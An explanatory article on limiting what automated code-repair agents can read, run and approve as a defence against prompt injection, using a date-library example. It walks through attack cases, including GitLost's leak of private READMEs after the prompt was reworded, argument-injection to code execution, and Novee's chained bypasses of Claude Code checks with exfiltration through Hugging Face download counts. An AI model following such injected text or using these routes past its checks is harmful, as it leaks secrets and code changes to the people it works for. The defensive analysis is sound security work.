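# Limiting what an automated code-repair agent can change and approve, as a defence against prompt injection

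## Automated repair agents and how injected text reaches them

An automated repair agent is a language model with tools that takes a report of a fault in a program and produces a code change to fix it. The report can be a user's complaint, a failing test or an alert from a security scanner. The tools let the model open files, run commands and send its change to the program's maintainers. SWE-agent, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover are well-known examples.

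On a public project, many of the reports come from strangers. A stranger can put instructions for the agent in a report, and if the model follows them, the stranger can do whatever the agent can do. Designers therefore control what the agent reads, which commands it runs, which credentials it can reach, whether it can write anything except a proposed patch, and whether it can approve or release its own work. These limits are meant to hold even when the model does not detect the injected instructions.

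### One repair from start to finish

A repository holds a project's code and the history of changes to it. Sites such as GitHub host repositories, and anyone can read the public ones. An issue is a post on the repository's page that reports a fault or asks for a feature, and other people reply in comments below it. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that waits for review before a maintainer merges it into the project.

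Projects automate much of the surrounding work with workflows. A workflow is a series of steps, defined in a file in the repository, that runs automatically after an event such as the arrival of a new issue. Many workflows build the program and run its tests after every change, a practice called continuous integration (CI). Workflows run on a machine called the CI runner. A workflow acts on the repository using a workflow token, a credential whose permissions the project sets for each job. The project might allow one job only to read code and another to push changes, post comments or approve pull requests.

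Suppose a small public library for handling dates crashes on 29 February, and a user files an issue. The issue starts a workflow, which starts a repair agent on a runner. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026) describes what typically follows. One filter may check the report for injected or unsafe text, and another may check whether the fault is suitable for an agent to fix. The agent reads the issue, finds the relevant code and tries to reproduce the crash, often inside a container (an isolated environment on the same machine). Here, it would build the library and run a test that uses 29 February as input. Once the crash appears, the agent edits the code and reruns the tests. If they pass, the system opens a pull request and CI tests the change. A second model may review it, and a static analyser, which searches code for known kinds of error without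 running it, may scan it. A maintainer then reads the change and decides whether to accept it.

By the time a maintainer reviews the patch, however carefully, machines have already run code that a stranger influenced. The agent ran commands to reproduce a fault that the stranger described, and CI ran the resulting patch, including any new tests. Przymus and colleagues point out that test code in a generated patch can read secrets from a poorly isolated CI machine or call out to another server.

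### Where outsiders can write

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker can type this text directly into a chat window, but it nearly always reaches a repair agent indirectly, inside something the agent fetched for its work. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this indirect form "agent hijacking".

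Issues and their comments are the easiest route for injected text, since anyone with an account can write one. Requiring a login does little to prevent this, because fake identities are sold on marketplaces, as Przymus and colleagues note. Pull requests carry text in their titles and descriptions as well as in the code. The code itself contains comments, configuration files and test data, any of which an outside contributor may have written. A project also downloads dependencies, which are packages by other people that it needs in order to run, and an agent looking for a fault may well read their source and documentation. It may also look up web pages. Agents also load instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, as guidance from their operators. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes desktop tests in which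 OpenAI's Codex followed a planted instruction file in over 90% of attempts and Claude Code followed another in about half.

Injected text can be hidden from maintainers in an issue's HTML comments, which a browser does not display but a model reading the raw text receives. A study by the security firm Radware and the Technion, summarised in HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*, found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI systems in issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub. About 67% were notes that development teams had left for their own agents, and only 43, about 2%, were attacks on somebody else's agent. Deleting all hidden text would therefore remove far more legitimate notes than attacks. Of the attacks, 44% were attempts to obtain credentials. The study mainly concerns agents that sort issues and review code, but a repair agent reads the same issues.

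A count of hidden text also misses attacks that use visible text. An adversarial bug report, for example, is a plausible bug report written to make a repair agent produce a harmful change. Przymus and colleagues gave SWE-agent 51 of these reports, and in 46 cases it produced a patch that served the attacker's aim.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. The engineers had also given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One user, who had no permission to write to the billing file, named it as the file for debugging output, and the compiler used its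 own permission to overwrite it.

Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the company that installed it, and could not keep them apart. Checking file names did not help much, because some users had good reasons for writing to other directories and nobody could list every sensitive file in advance. The engineers then added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, unforgeable tickets that each identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user who may not write to the billing file has no ticket for it to give.

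A repair agent is in the compiler's position. The person who files an issue has only the authority to file issues, but the maintainers give the agent a token that can change the code, and the agent uses that token when it acts on a sentence in the issue. Its position is worse in one respect, because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's report as one run of text, and any part of that text can affect any part of the output. Hardy's compiler received the user's file name in a known slot, so a better system could track where the name came from. A model cannot dependably declare on whose behalf it is issuing a command, so the system around it has to separate the operator's authority from the stranger's. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined freedom from confused deputy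 attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted inputs can influence things that ought to be trustworthy.

### Least privilege

A deputy that may be confused should have as little authority as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

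Three of their other principles apply to repair agents. The system should deny access unless a rule permits it, so that a forgotten case leads to a refusal that somebody notices. It should check every access to every object. Where feasible, a sensitive act should require two keys held by different parties, so that no single deception is enough. This last principle is the usual reason that whoever wrote a change should not also endorse it (endorsement is an act, such as approving or merging, that raises the trust placed in a change).

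Least privilege is hard to apply to a repair agent because nobody knows before the repair which files matter or which commands will reproduce the fault. In *Under the hood*, which describes the security design of its agent-running workflows, GitHub acknowledges that coding work needs broad access to compilers, interpreters, scripts and the state of the repository, and that keeping all secrets away from an agent involves a trade-off between security and usefulness. Brennan (2025), writing for the maker of OpenHands in *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents*, argues that least privilege matters at least as much for agents as for people, but adds that the policies take time to set up and that small companies rarely have them. Still, some powers are plainly unnecessary. For example, an agent can fix a crash that occurs on 29 February without the power to approve the fix.

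### Containment, stated exactly

Let C be the agent's capability scope: the full set of reads, commands, writes and approvals that the surrounding system lets the agent perform, whatever the model decides. (The word "capability" is broader here than Hardy's ticket.) Let R(C) be the set of effects that some sequence of those actions can bring about. For any output m that the model might produce, let E(m) be the effects that follow. The agent is contained when

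E(m) ⊆ R(C) for every possible m.

The definition does not depend on how likely the model is to misbehave. One can test a design against it by assuming that the attacker, not the model, chooses every action. GitHub takes this approach, assuming that "an agent will try to read and write state that it shouldn't".

R(C) is often larger than it first appears. Suppose an agent has no permission to read a project's secrets but can add a test, and CI runs that test on a machine where the secrets are readable. The agent can then reach the secrets through the test. A designer therefore has to trace what other machines do with the result of each permitted action. Removing a permission can never enlarge R(C), so each restriction is safe to add, and the designer only has to determine how much it shrinks the set.

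Containment does not prevent two kinds of harm. The first is harm inside R(C). If the agent may propose patches, a patch that quietly removes a security check is a permitted effect. The second comes from flaws in whatever enforces C, such as a firewall rule that misses a case or a command filter that misreads its input, which make the real system permit more than its designers specified. Saltzer and Schroeder reported in 1975 that penetration exercises against many general-purpose systems had all found ways to obtain unauthorised information, and that even systems built with security as an important aim had flaws that let people bypass the intended limits.

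### Why designers do not rely on the model to refuse

Models recognise many prompt injections, and one that recognised them all would make most limits on a repair agent unnecessary. Brennan reports a test in which OpenHands, running on Claude Sonnet 4, read a planted instruction to download and run a script and warned the user instead of following it. He calls this "a soft block, not a hard one", because different wording or a different model may produce another result.

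The largest public measurement comes from an open prize competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 2.51% in the coding scenarios and 4.82% for agents using other kinds of tool.

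Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off their protective filters. The rates therefore do not predict how often attacks would succeed against a deployed agent. Even so, every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker can develop an attack on one system and use it on another. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The researchers conclude that deployments need defences in the architecture as well as better training.

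Newer models do considerably better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the firm that hosted the competition. Against Claude Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, as did 2.0% of attackers allowed 15 tries. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. For coding, VentureBeat reports that the earlier Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained environment. That is the best evidence for trusting the model, but 200 failed attempts, even if they were independent trials, are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. In a graphical environment without safeguards, attacks on the same model succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time.

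The rankings also change from test to test, which makes it hard to choose a model by them. In Gray Swan's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna was much weaker than Sol, at 43.9% within 15 attempts. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Luna did slightly better than Sol, at 2.94% against 3.77%. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but in another evaluation, without safeguards and with extended thinking, Anthropic measured 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 3.70% for Opus 5. When the Radware and Technion researchers replayed their 43 real attacks against five models, four never followed the injected instructions. Luna, a small, fast model of the sort that projects pick for handling issues in bulk, followed them eight times.

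Anyone can send a report to a public inbox, so an attacker can make many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker who sends 500 reports should expect one to succeed. Each report can go to a different project, so that no maintainer sees more than one. A low success rate is useful, but it doesn't limit what happens when an attempt works.

### The date library with every power switched on

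Suppose the maintainers of the date library set up their repair agent in the most convenient way. It starts on every new issue, whoever wrote it. It has a workflow token that can write to the repository, and it can approve pull requests. It also has a shell, so it can run any command on the runner, which has ordinary internet access. If the model follows instructions in one hostile issue, the issue's author could do any of the following.

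- Search the runner for credentials. GitHub warns that on an ordinary runner everything shares one trust domain, with tokens in environment variables and configuration files that every process can see, and that an agent with a shell can also look through SSH keys and workflow logs.
- Send out what the search finds, either to a server on the web or in a public comment on the issue, where it looks like part of the agent's normal output.
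- Use the token to change the library's code, or to change an instruction file so that later runs of the agent begin with the attacker's guidance.
- Have the agent open a pull request that weakens the library, for instance by undoing an earlier security fix, and then have the agent approve it.
- Fill the project with pointless issues and pull requests, using up the maintainers' time and the computing budget.

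The fourth can spread furthest. Many projects require an approving review before a change can enter their main branch. Here the agent supplies both the change and the review. If the project requires only one approval, the write token is enough to merge the change, and the next release carries it to every program that uses the library.

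## Limiting what the agent reads and who can start it

In the date library's convenient setup, anyone who files an issue both starts the agent and writes the text it works from. The maintainers can restrict which events start a run, which users can trigger one, which repositories the agent can read, and which posts in those repositories reach it. GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents inside a project's workflows, has a setting for each of these.

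### Starting a run

The file that defines a workflow lists the events that start it. The options in GitHub's *Triggers* include a new issue, a new comment, a label, a command typed in a comment, a schedule and a manual start. Strangers can open issues but normally cannot add labels, so if the date library's agent starts only when someone adds the label "ready for repair", a maintainer will usually have looked at the issue first. The project can also require a designated reviewer to approve each run before it begins.

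By default, GitHub also requires the account that caused the event to have write access or higher before an agentic workflow can start, according to the copy of GitHub's reference file in Libre-Chip's *GitHub Agentic Workflows*. A project can let anyone start one, and it can list bots that may do so whatever their role. Outsiders usually prepare their changes in a fork, their own copy of the repository, and pull requests from forks do not start an agentic workflow unless the project allows them.

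Ordinary workflows are easier to get wrong. awesome-copilot's *Triggers and Privilege* (2026), a guide to hardening them, compares two events that a stranger's pull request can trigger. A run started by `pull_request` gets a read-only token and no secrets, while one started by `pull_request_target` gets the project's secrets and a token with write access.

These rules all concern who starts the agent, but someone else may have written the text it reads. For example, a nightly run that outsiders cannot start may still read every issue filed that day. If a bot labels or assigns every new issue and the project lets that bot start the agent, a stranger can also start the agent by filing an issue.

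### Choosing the repositories

GitHub explains that an agentic workflow can read other repositories if its author gives it a personal access token. This credential carries some or all of a person's own access, so it may cover private repositories unrelated to the task.

Another setting limits which repositories the agent's GitHub tools may read. It can allow all repositories (the default), only public ones, or those that match a list of names and patterns. GitHub's *Maintaining Repos with Agentic Workflows* recommends the setting to prevent unnecessary reads across repositories, but its example permits every repository under one owner. If an organisation keeps private code beside a public library, that pattern lets the agent read the private code. An agent that fixes the date library needs that library's repository, so the maintainers can list just that one by name.

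### Integrity filtering, step by step

Within the permitted repositories, GitHub can filter content by how far the project trusts it. GitHub gives each issue, comment, pull request and commit an integrity level, and the maintainers set the lowest level the agent may read. GitHub defines five levels, shown here with examples from the date library.

| Level | What qualifies | In the date library |
|---|---|---|
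| merged | Merged pull requests and all commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them | The leap-year code, including parts that strangers contributed |
| approved | Posts by owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots; pull requests that do not come from forks; everything in a private repository | A maintainer's reply confirming the crash |
| unapproved | Posts by contributors and first-time contributors | A comment from a user who once fixed a typo |
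| none | Posts by everyone else | The original report of the 29 February crash |
| blocked | Posts by accounts on the project's block list | Anything from a known spammer |

An item's starting level depends on its author's relationship to the project, on whether a maintainer has merged it, and on whether the repository is private. GitHub then applies the first of these rules that matches:

1. If the author is on the block list, the item becomes blocked, and nothing can raise it.
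2. If the item carries a label that the project uses for refusals, it drops to none.
3. If the author is on a list of trusted users, the item rises to at least approved.
4. If the item carries an approval label, it rises to at least approved.

If no rule matches, the item keeps its starting level. Projects can also switch on reactions, so that a thumbs-up from an owner, member or collaborator raises a post to approved and a thumbs-down lowers it to none.

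The filter runs in a gateway, a separate program that handles the agent's tool calls to GitHub. When the agent requests the open issues, the gateway fetches them, works out each one's level and passes on only those that meet the minimum. It logs the author of each issue it withholds and the reason, so maintainers can check which reports the agent did not receive. No language model takes part in the decision, and an attacker cannot change the result by rewording a post. This is the main advantage over filters that look for suspicious content. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls content filtering a cat-and-mouse game, because attackers learn to rephrase their text or split it across several fields.

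The token determines what the gateway can fetch, and the filter can only remove items from that result before the agent reads it. If a maintainer mistakenly puts an approval label on a hostile issue, the agent will read the issue, but the label does not give it access to any repository that the token does not cover.

For public repositories, GitHub sets the default minimum level to "approved". At that level, the date library's agent can read the code and the maintainer's reply, but not the report the maintainer was answering. It also can't read a comment from the user who once fixed a typo, or a crash report from somebody new. If the maintainer quotes the report in the reply, the agent receives the quoted words, because the level depends on who posted the comment. GitHub recommends "approved" or "merged" for workflows that change code, and "none" only for jobs such as spam detection, where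 nobody applies the output without review.

The filter has gaps. GitHub Next acknowledges that it still lets through content from a maintainer's account after an attacker has taken the account over. Setup steps that run before the agent go through a simpler filter, which applies the minimum level but not the block list or the labels. The gateway handles only tool calls, but some of GitHub's example workflows copy the text of the triggering issue straight into the model's prompt. The rule on who may start a run matters more for that text.

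Limiting the agent's repositories shrinks R(C), the set of effects that a hijacked agent can cause. The author filter leaves R(C) mostly unchanged but reduces the number of people who can hijack the agent.

### GitLost

Levi's *GitLost*, which the security firm Noma published on 6 July 2026, describes an agent that answered issues and did not fix code. Its workflow started when someone assigned an issue, and the agent read the issue's title and body. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. Its permitted output was a comment on the issue.

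Noma's researchers filed an issue in a public repository that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. An automation assigned the issue, and the assignment started the agent. The agent followed the instructions in the issue, fetched the README files (introductory pages) of one public and one private repository, and posted both in a comment that anyone could read. The same run also targeted a third repository, which had no README, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

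The model had refused a plainer version of the request, and the researchers varied the wording until it complied. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) points out that they used their own repositories. The case therefore shows what this configuration permits, but not how many organisations use it.

Noma treats the case as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Levi attributes it to the lack of a strict boundary between the operator's instructions and untrusted text. Speaking to DevOps.com for *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, he also described a mismatch between where the agent's permissions lie and where its inputs come from.

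GitHub did not answer questions from The Register, according to The Next Web's *'GitLost'*, so its documentation is the best guide to its position. The documentation describes reading across repositories as an option that a workflow's author turns on by supplying a token, so by that account the leak comes from how the workflow is configured. Noma had proposed a warning about sharing keys between repositories, which The Next Web reported that GitHub had not added. Kiteworks's *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* reports that GitHub did update its documentation after the disclosure and that Noma considers the design flaw unresolved.

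Both descriptions seem right but incomplete. The boundary Levi describes is missing, but no current model can reliably provide it, so a warning to workflow authors is more useful than it sounds. An organisation could have prevented this leak by leaving out the token. The default integrity filter helps less here because a workflow that answers issues from the public has to let them through.

### How read-only access discloses private data

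GitHub gives agentic workflows read-only permissions by default, which prevent the agent from altering a repository. If the agent also has permission to post even one comment, it can copy anything it can read to a place where everyone can read it, so read-only access does not guarantee that a repository's contents stay private.

*GitInject* (2026) uses Simon Willison's name for this combination, the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Others had found the combination on GitHub before Noma did. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison described an attack of May 2025 in which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used an issue in a public repository to make an agent disclose its user's private information. That agent's tools could read repositories and open pull requests. Even a repair agent that can never post a comment could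 disclose private text through a pull request, because pull requests on a public project are public. The text could go into the description, a code comment or a test file. A separate check before publication helps only if it can tell private text from public text, and a private README may contain nothing that looks like a password.

GitHub's integrity filter is one part of a more general scheme, decentralised information flow control, and another part of that scheme would have caught the leak. Each agent a and each item x carries a set of secrecy tags S, which record the private sources involved, and a set of integrity tags I, which record how far the project trusts it. For an agent that reads, I(a) is the minimum it accepts. GitHub Next gives two rules:

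- a may read x only if S(x) ⊆ S(a) and I(x) ⊇ I(a).
- a may write to x only if S(x) ⊇ S(a) and I(x) ⊆ I(a).

To read the private README, the agent must carry the private repository's secrecy tag. A public comment thread carries no such tag, so S(x) ⊇ S(a) is false and the agent is not allowed to post there. However, GitHub Next says that the system currently tracks secrecy tags without enforcing them, and that integrity filtering cannot prevent leaks across repositories. Enforcement would also stop an agent cleared to read private code from posting harmless public replies. This would not be a problem for the date library, because its agent has no reason to read private code.

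### Starting from a crash

For some faults, the agent does not need to read what the stranger wrote. In *PATCHAGENT*, Yu, Guo and colleagues built a repair agent that starts from an input known to trigger a fault. The program runs on that input with a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors as they happen. The sanitizer's report gives the kind of error, the file and line where it occurred, and the chain of function calls that led there.

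The agent receives this report and can view lines of code or look up where a function or variable is defined. It writes a patch, and a separate verifier replays the failing input and runs the project's tests. If the patch fails, the agent revises it or looks at more code. On 178 real vulnerabilities, using models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, the system produced patches that passed both checks in 92.13% of cases. This result shows that an agent can fix many memory errors without a written account from the person who found them, though it doesn't measure resistance to injection.

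The date library could use the same approach. Its issue form could have a field for the date that causes the crash, limited to a year, a month and a day. A script without a language model would run the library on that date in an isolated container, then give the agent the type of error and its location. A date in that format can't contain an instruction. The agent also wouldn't see any story an attacker wrote in the bug report to justify a harmful change.

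The script has to discard more than the original report, though, because error messages often quote the input that caused them. If the form accepted free text and the library returned an error quoting a string it could not parse, the attacker's text would reach the model inside an official-looking message.

This approach suits crashes best because a machine can recognise them. If the library instead returns the wrong week number for some dates, someone has to supply the right answer, and a stranger could supply a false one. Feature requests, complaints about confusing behaviour and faults that appear only on the user's own machine are even harder to reduce to a few fixed fields.

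### What still arrives through the code

An agent that never sees an issue still has to read the program, and often more of it than the crash report covers. One of Yu and colleagues' examples is a memory error in a program called WASM3. The sanitizer identified the line where the program failed, but the mistake was in another function that did not appear in the report, so the agent had to search for it.

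Integrity filtering does not remove text that outsiders have left in the program's files, because anything on the main branch has the highest integrity level, merged. A maintainer who accepted a stranger's patch presumably checked that the code worked, but may not have considered whether a model would treat a comment in it as an instruction, especially if the project had no agent at the time.

Some text bypasses the gateway because the agent reads the runner's copy of the repository, and any dependencies the build has downloaded, as ordinary files. If the agent works on a stranger's proposed change, that copy may include a new or altered instruction file. Designers can avoid this route by deleting instruction files from the working copy or using the main branch's versions. Deleting every comment from the code would be a cruder measure that makes the program harder to understand, and hostile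 text could still sit in a variable name or a test file.

### The case for reading strangers' reports

These filters make a repair agent less useful to a public project, which wants the agent to deal with faults that strangers find. If the agent reads only what maintainers write, the maintainers have to do much of the work they hoped to hand over. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* quotes a commenter, mcv, who makes this point by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Programmers stopped SQL injection by treating the form's contents purely as data. According to mcv, this remedy is not available for prompt injection, because the user's input is supposed to be an instruction.

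A bug report does work as an instruction in one respect, since it should influence what the agent tries to fix, but it should not influence which other repositories the agent reads. The objection therefore doesn't apply to a limit on repositories, which doesn't hinder honest reporters. It is a stronger argument against author filters, because they hide honest reports along with hostile ones.

A project can reduce this drawback by having a maintainer read each report and add an approval label. This takes less time than fixing the fault, but the protection depends on the maintainer noticing any injected instructions. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) reports injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors, including one hidden in an HTML comment. A maintainer reading the rendered issue would not have seen that comment, so the system should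 strip hidden text or show the maintainer exactly what the agent will receive. The issue's author may also edit it after the label is added. GitHub can lock an issue while the agent is running, but this doesn't prevent edits between the approval and the start of the run.

Another compromise is to let a weaker agent read everything and summarise the reports for the repair agent. This helps only if the summary keeps the low trust level of its source. GitHub's rules assign levels largely by author, and posts by trusted bots count as approved. If the first agent posts its summary from an account on the trusted list, a stranger's instruction could reach the repair agent counting as approved. A summary made of fixed fields, such as a version number and a failing date, is much safer than a paragraph.

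The date library could reasonably send reports of reproducible crashes to the agent through the form and hold other reports until a maintainer has read them, though some legitimate reports would then wait longer. A project with nobody to read reports could set the minimum level to none, but then anyone with an account could try to redirect the agent.

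## Restricting tools and commands

Even a careful filter will let some hostile text reach the agent. The effect of that text depends on the program around the model, often called the harness. The model can only request actions, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness carries out these requests, so it can also block them.

### What a rule can restrict

Designers restrict which tools an agent has, which commands its shell accepts, which arguments each command accepts (the options and values that follow the command's name), and which file paths a tool may access. The date library could have a rule of each kind.

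| What the rule restricts | A rule for the date library | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent has a file reader, an editor and a shell, but no tool for web pages | Anything those three tools accept |
| Commands | The shell runs only the test runner and the version-control program | Every option of those two programs |
| Arguments | The test runner takes the name of one test and no options | Whatever the code in that test does |
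| Paths | The editor changes files only in the source directory | Any content in those files, and links that lead out of the directory |

Leaving out a tool is the simplest restriction, because nobody has to predict how an attacker might misuse it. However, the code behind an allowed tool can change. Many agents get extra tools from plugins, and a project can pin a plugin to a version that somebody has reviewed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes a flaw in version pinning that the research group AIR found in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. None of the four checked that the code it fetched was the pinned version, so someone who controlled a plugin's repository could replace a tool that the project had approved. Anthropic and OpenAI patched their agents. By mid-September 2026 Microsoft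 had not, and Google had deprecated Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

Path rules matter even for an agent without a shell. Microsoft warns that an attacker who influences Claude Code in a workflow may be able to direct its file-reading tool to sensitive files on the CI runner. A rule that compares file names can also fail, because a symbolic link in one directory can send a write to a file elsewhere. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, describes an approval prompt that named a project settings file when the link led to the file that controls who can log in to the machine. Anthropic noted that Claude Code had included warnings about such links since February 2026, before the security firm Wiz reported the problem. No user is there to read a warning in an unattended workflow, so the harness has to resolve the link and check the real location itself.

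### One file to read and one to edit

Suppose the date library's maintainers make the agent's tools as narrow as they can. The script that reproduces a crash writes the type of error, its location and the source of the failing function to `crash.txt`. The agent has two tools. One returns the contents of `crash.txt` and takes no arguments. The other replaces the contents of `leap.py`, which holds the leap-year code, and takes only the new text. The agent has no shell, and neither tool accepts a path, so it cannot specify another file.

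Let w be the text that the agent submits. The agent's tools can make only one lasting change on the runner:

leap.py := w, where w may be any string.

R(C), the set of effects a hijacked agent can cause, includes this change for every possible w, along with everything other machines then do with w. An attacker who fully controls the model could still do the following.

- Change the library's behaviour, for instance by removing a check on its input.
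- Run code elsewhere. When CI loads `leap.py` to test it, any commands in w run with the files, credentials and network access of the CI machine.
- Publish the contents of `crash.txt` by copying them into w, if the change becomes a public pull request.
- Leave a comment in w for another agent, such as an AI reviewer, which may treat it as an instruction.
- Use up computing time with an enormous file or a loop that never ends.

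The workflow may add an effect that isn't in the list of tools. If it posts the model's closing message on the issue, the attacker can also publish text there.

This still allows far less than the convenient setup did. The agent can't search the runner for credentials, edit an instruction file or approve a pull request, unless the machine that later runs w can do those things. But the agent can fix only faults in `leap.py`. An agent this restricted might never have found the cause of the WASM3 error, which lay outside the crash report.

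### Commands that start other programs

Most repair agents have a shell because they need to build programs and run tests. A common compromise is to list the commands the agent may run without approval. But many ordinary commands can start other programs. For example, a test runner may have an option to run the tests through another program, and a search tool may have an option to pass each file through a converter first. If the harness checks only the command's name, an attacker can use a permitted program to start a forbidden one.

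Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) reports this weakness in three popular coding agents, which the security firm did not name because disclosure to the vendors was still under way. In each case, a single prompt made the agent run code the researchers chose without the required human approval.

One agent let the model run unit tests with any options. The researchers used one of these options to start programs that were not on the list of permitted commands. Another agent had a shorter list, blocked the best-known dangerous options and asked a person before creating a file. The researchers used two permitted commands with unrestricted options, one to create a file and the other to execute it. In the third agent, the model could not run commands directly. It called tools, and ordinary code built the commands from its input. The code for file search inserted the model's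 search text without marking it as data, so the search program read it as an option.

Many harnesses run commands without a shell interpreter, which prevents an attacker from joining several commands together with punctuation. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't restrict the options passed to each command. Trail of Bits calls lists of safe commands "fundamentally flawed" without a sandbox to isolate what a command does from the rest of the machine. It argues that common utilities have hundreds of options between them and that filters will miss some. It prefers handlers to these lists, especially handlers that mark where the options end and the data begins, and it prefers a sandbox to either.

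A permitted command can start another program even when its arguments are normal. Git, the version-control program, reads settings from the repository it is working in, and some of these settings name programs for it to run. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws in seven coding agents that could let a repository received from someone else run commands. Four of the flaws remained unpatched at publication. Cloning a repository does not normally copy its settings, so an agent working on a fresh clone is less exposed than a developer who opens a folder that somebody sent.

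Better argument checks can't secure a repair agent, because its job is to change code and then run it. An agent that may edit a test and run it can run anything the test's language can express, even if it can't pass any options to the test command. Command and argument rules therefore suit agents that triage issues much better than agents that fix code. A repair agent's build and tests have to run somewhere that arbitrary code can do little harm.

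### Novee's tests on the vendors' own repositories

Coding agents usually combine several restrictions. Elad Meged of Novee Security looked for places where one check depended on another, and found them in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. He tested each agent on its vendor's own repository with the default configuration. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore could not blame a user's mistake. News outlets reported the first findings in late July 2026, and Meged presented the full attacks at Black Hat USA in August. The workflows he tested handled incoming issues and did not repair code, but repair agents can run on the same three products.

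#### Claude Code's command checks

Anthropic's workflow passed shell commands through 23 security checks. According to Witts, the checks accepted the value of one Git option as a harmless string, but Git used it as the location of a program to run. Meged could therefore run code of his choice on the CI runner. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that this let him read arbitrary files and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's API.

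According to Witts, Anthropic then removed the agent's access to the shell, and Meged got secrets out through commands that the harness approved automatically because they only read data. In an interview for Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged said that such a leak results from two decisions that are each reasonable by themselves. The harness approves a command because it looks safe, and a later stage publishes the output by default.

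His last route was Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. CVE-2026-54316 covers only this route, although some accounts attach that number to the whole series. (CVE numbers identify publicly known security flaws.) According to the official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code had pre-approved all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models. The agent could fetch any page there without a permission prompt, and the operator's list of allowed tools did not apply. Hugging Face counts downloads, so an attacker could publish files there and recover stolen data from the pattern of requests for them, without the agent ever contacting the attacker's own server.

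Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163, and GitLab's copy of the advisory says users with automatic updates have already received the fix. The MITRE record rates the severity 6.0 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the standard scoring system, while Intruder, a vulnerability tracker, also lists a rating of 9.1 under version 3.1. The ratings differ partly because only the higher one treats the attacker as able to alter data. The MITRE record describes only theft, so the lower rating fits it better in that respect.

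Meged told Help Net Security that he learned from each patch where the boundary had moved and therefore where to look next. He thinks that paying a separate bounty for each bypass encourages a vendor to consider the problem closed when it isn't. He also said the fixes were neither lazy nor inadequate, and each one closed the hole he had reported. The patches did reduce what he could do, from running arbitrary programs on the runner to covertly extracting data, which is still serious if the data includes a credential.

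#### Gemini CLI's isolation

Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), explains that Gemini CLI ignored detailed command lists when it ran in a mode that approves actions automatically. An operator who correctly set a list to permit only one harmless command had in effect permitted all of them. When Gemini CLI ran without a user present, it also trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it. If that folder contained a stranger's pull request, the stranger could supply settings that led to code execution.

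Gemini CLI also failed to keep secrets from the commands it started. It removed them from the environment variables it passed to those commands, but the parent process still had them. Witts reports that a child process could read them through `/proc`, the part of Linux's file system that describes running processes.

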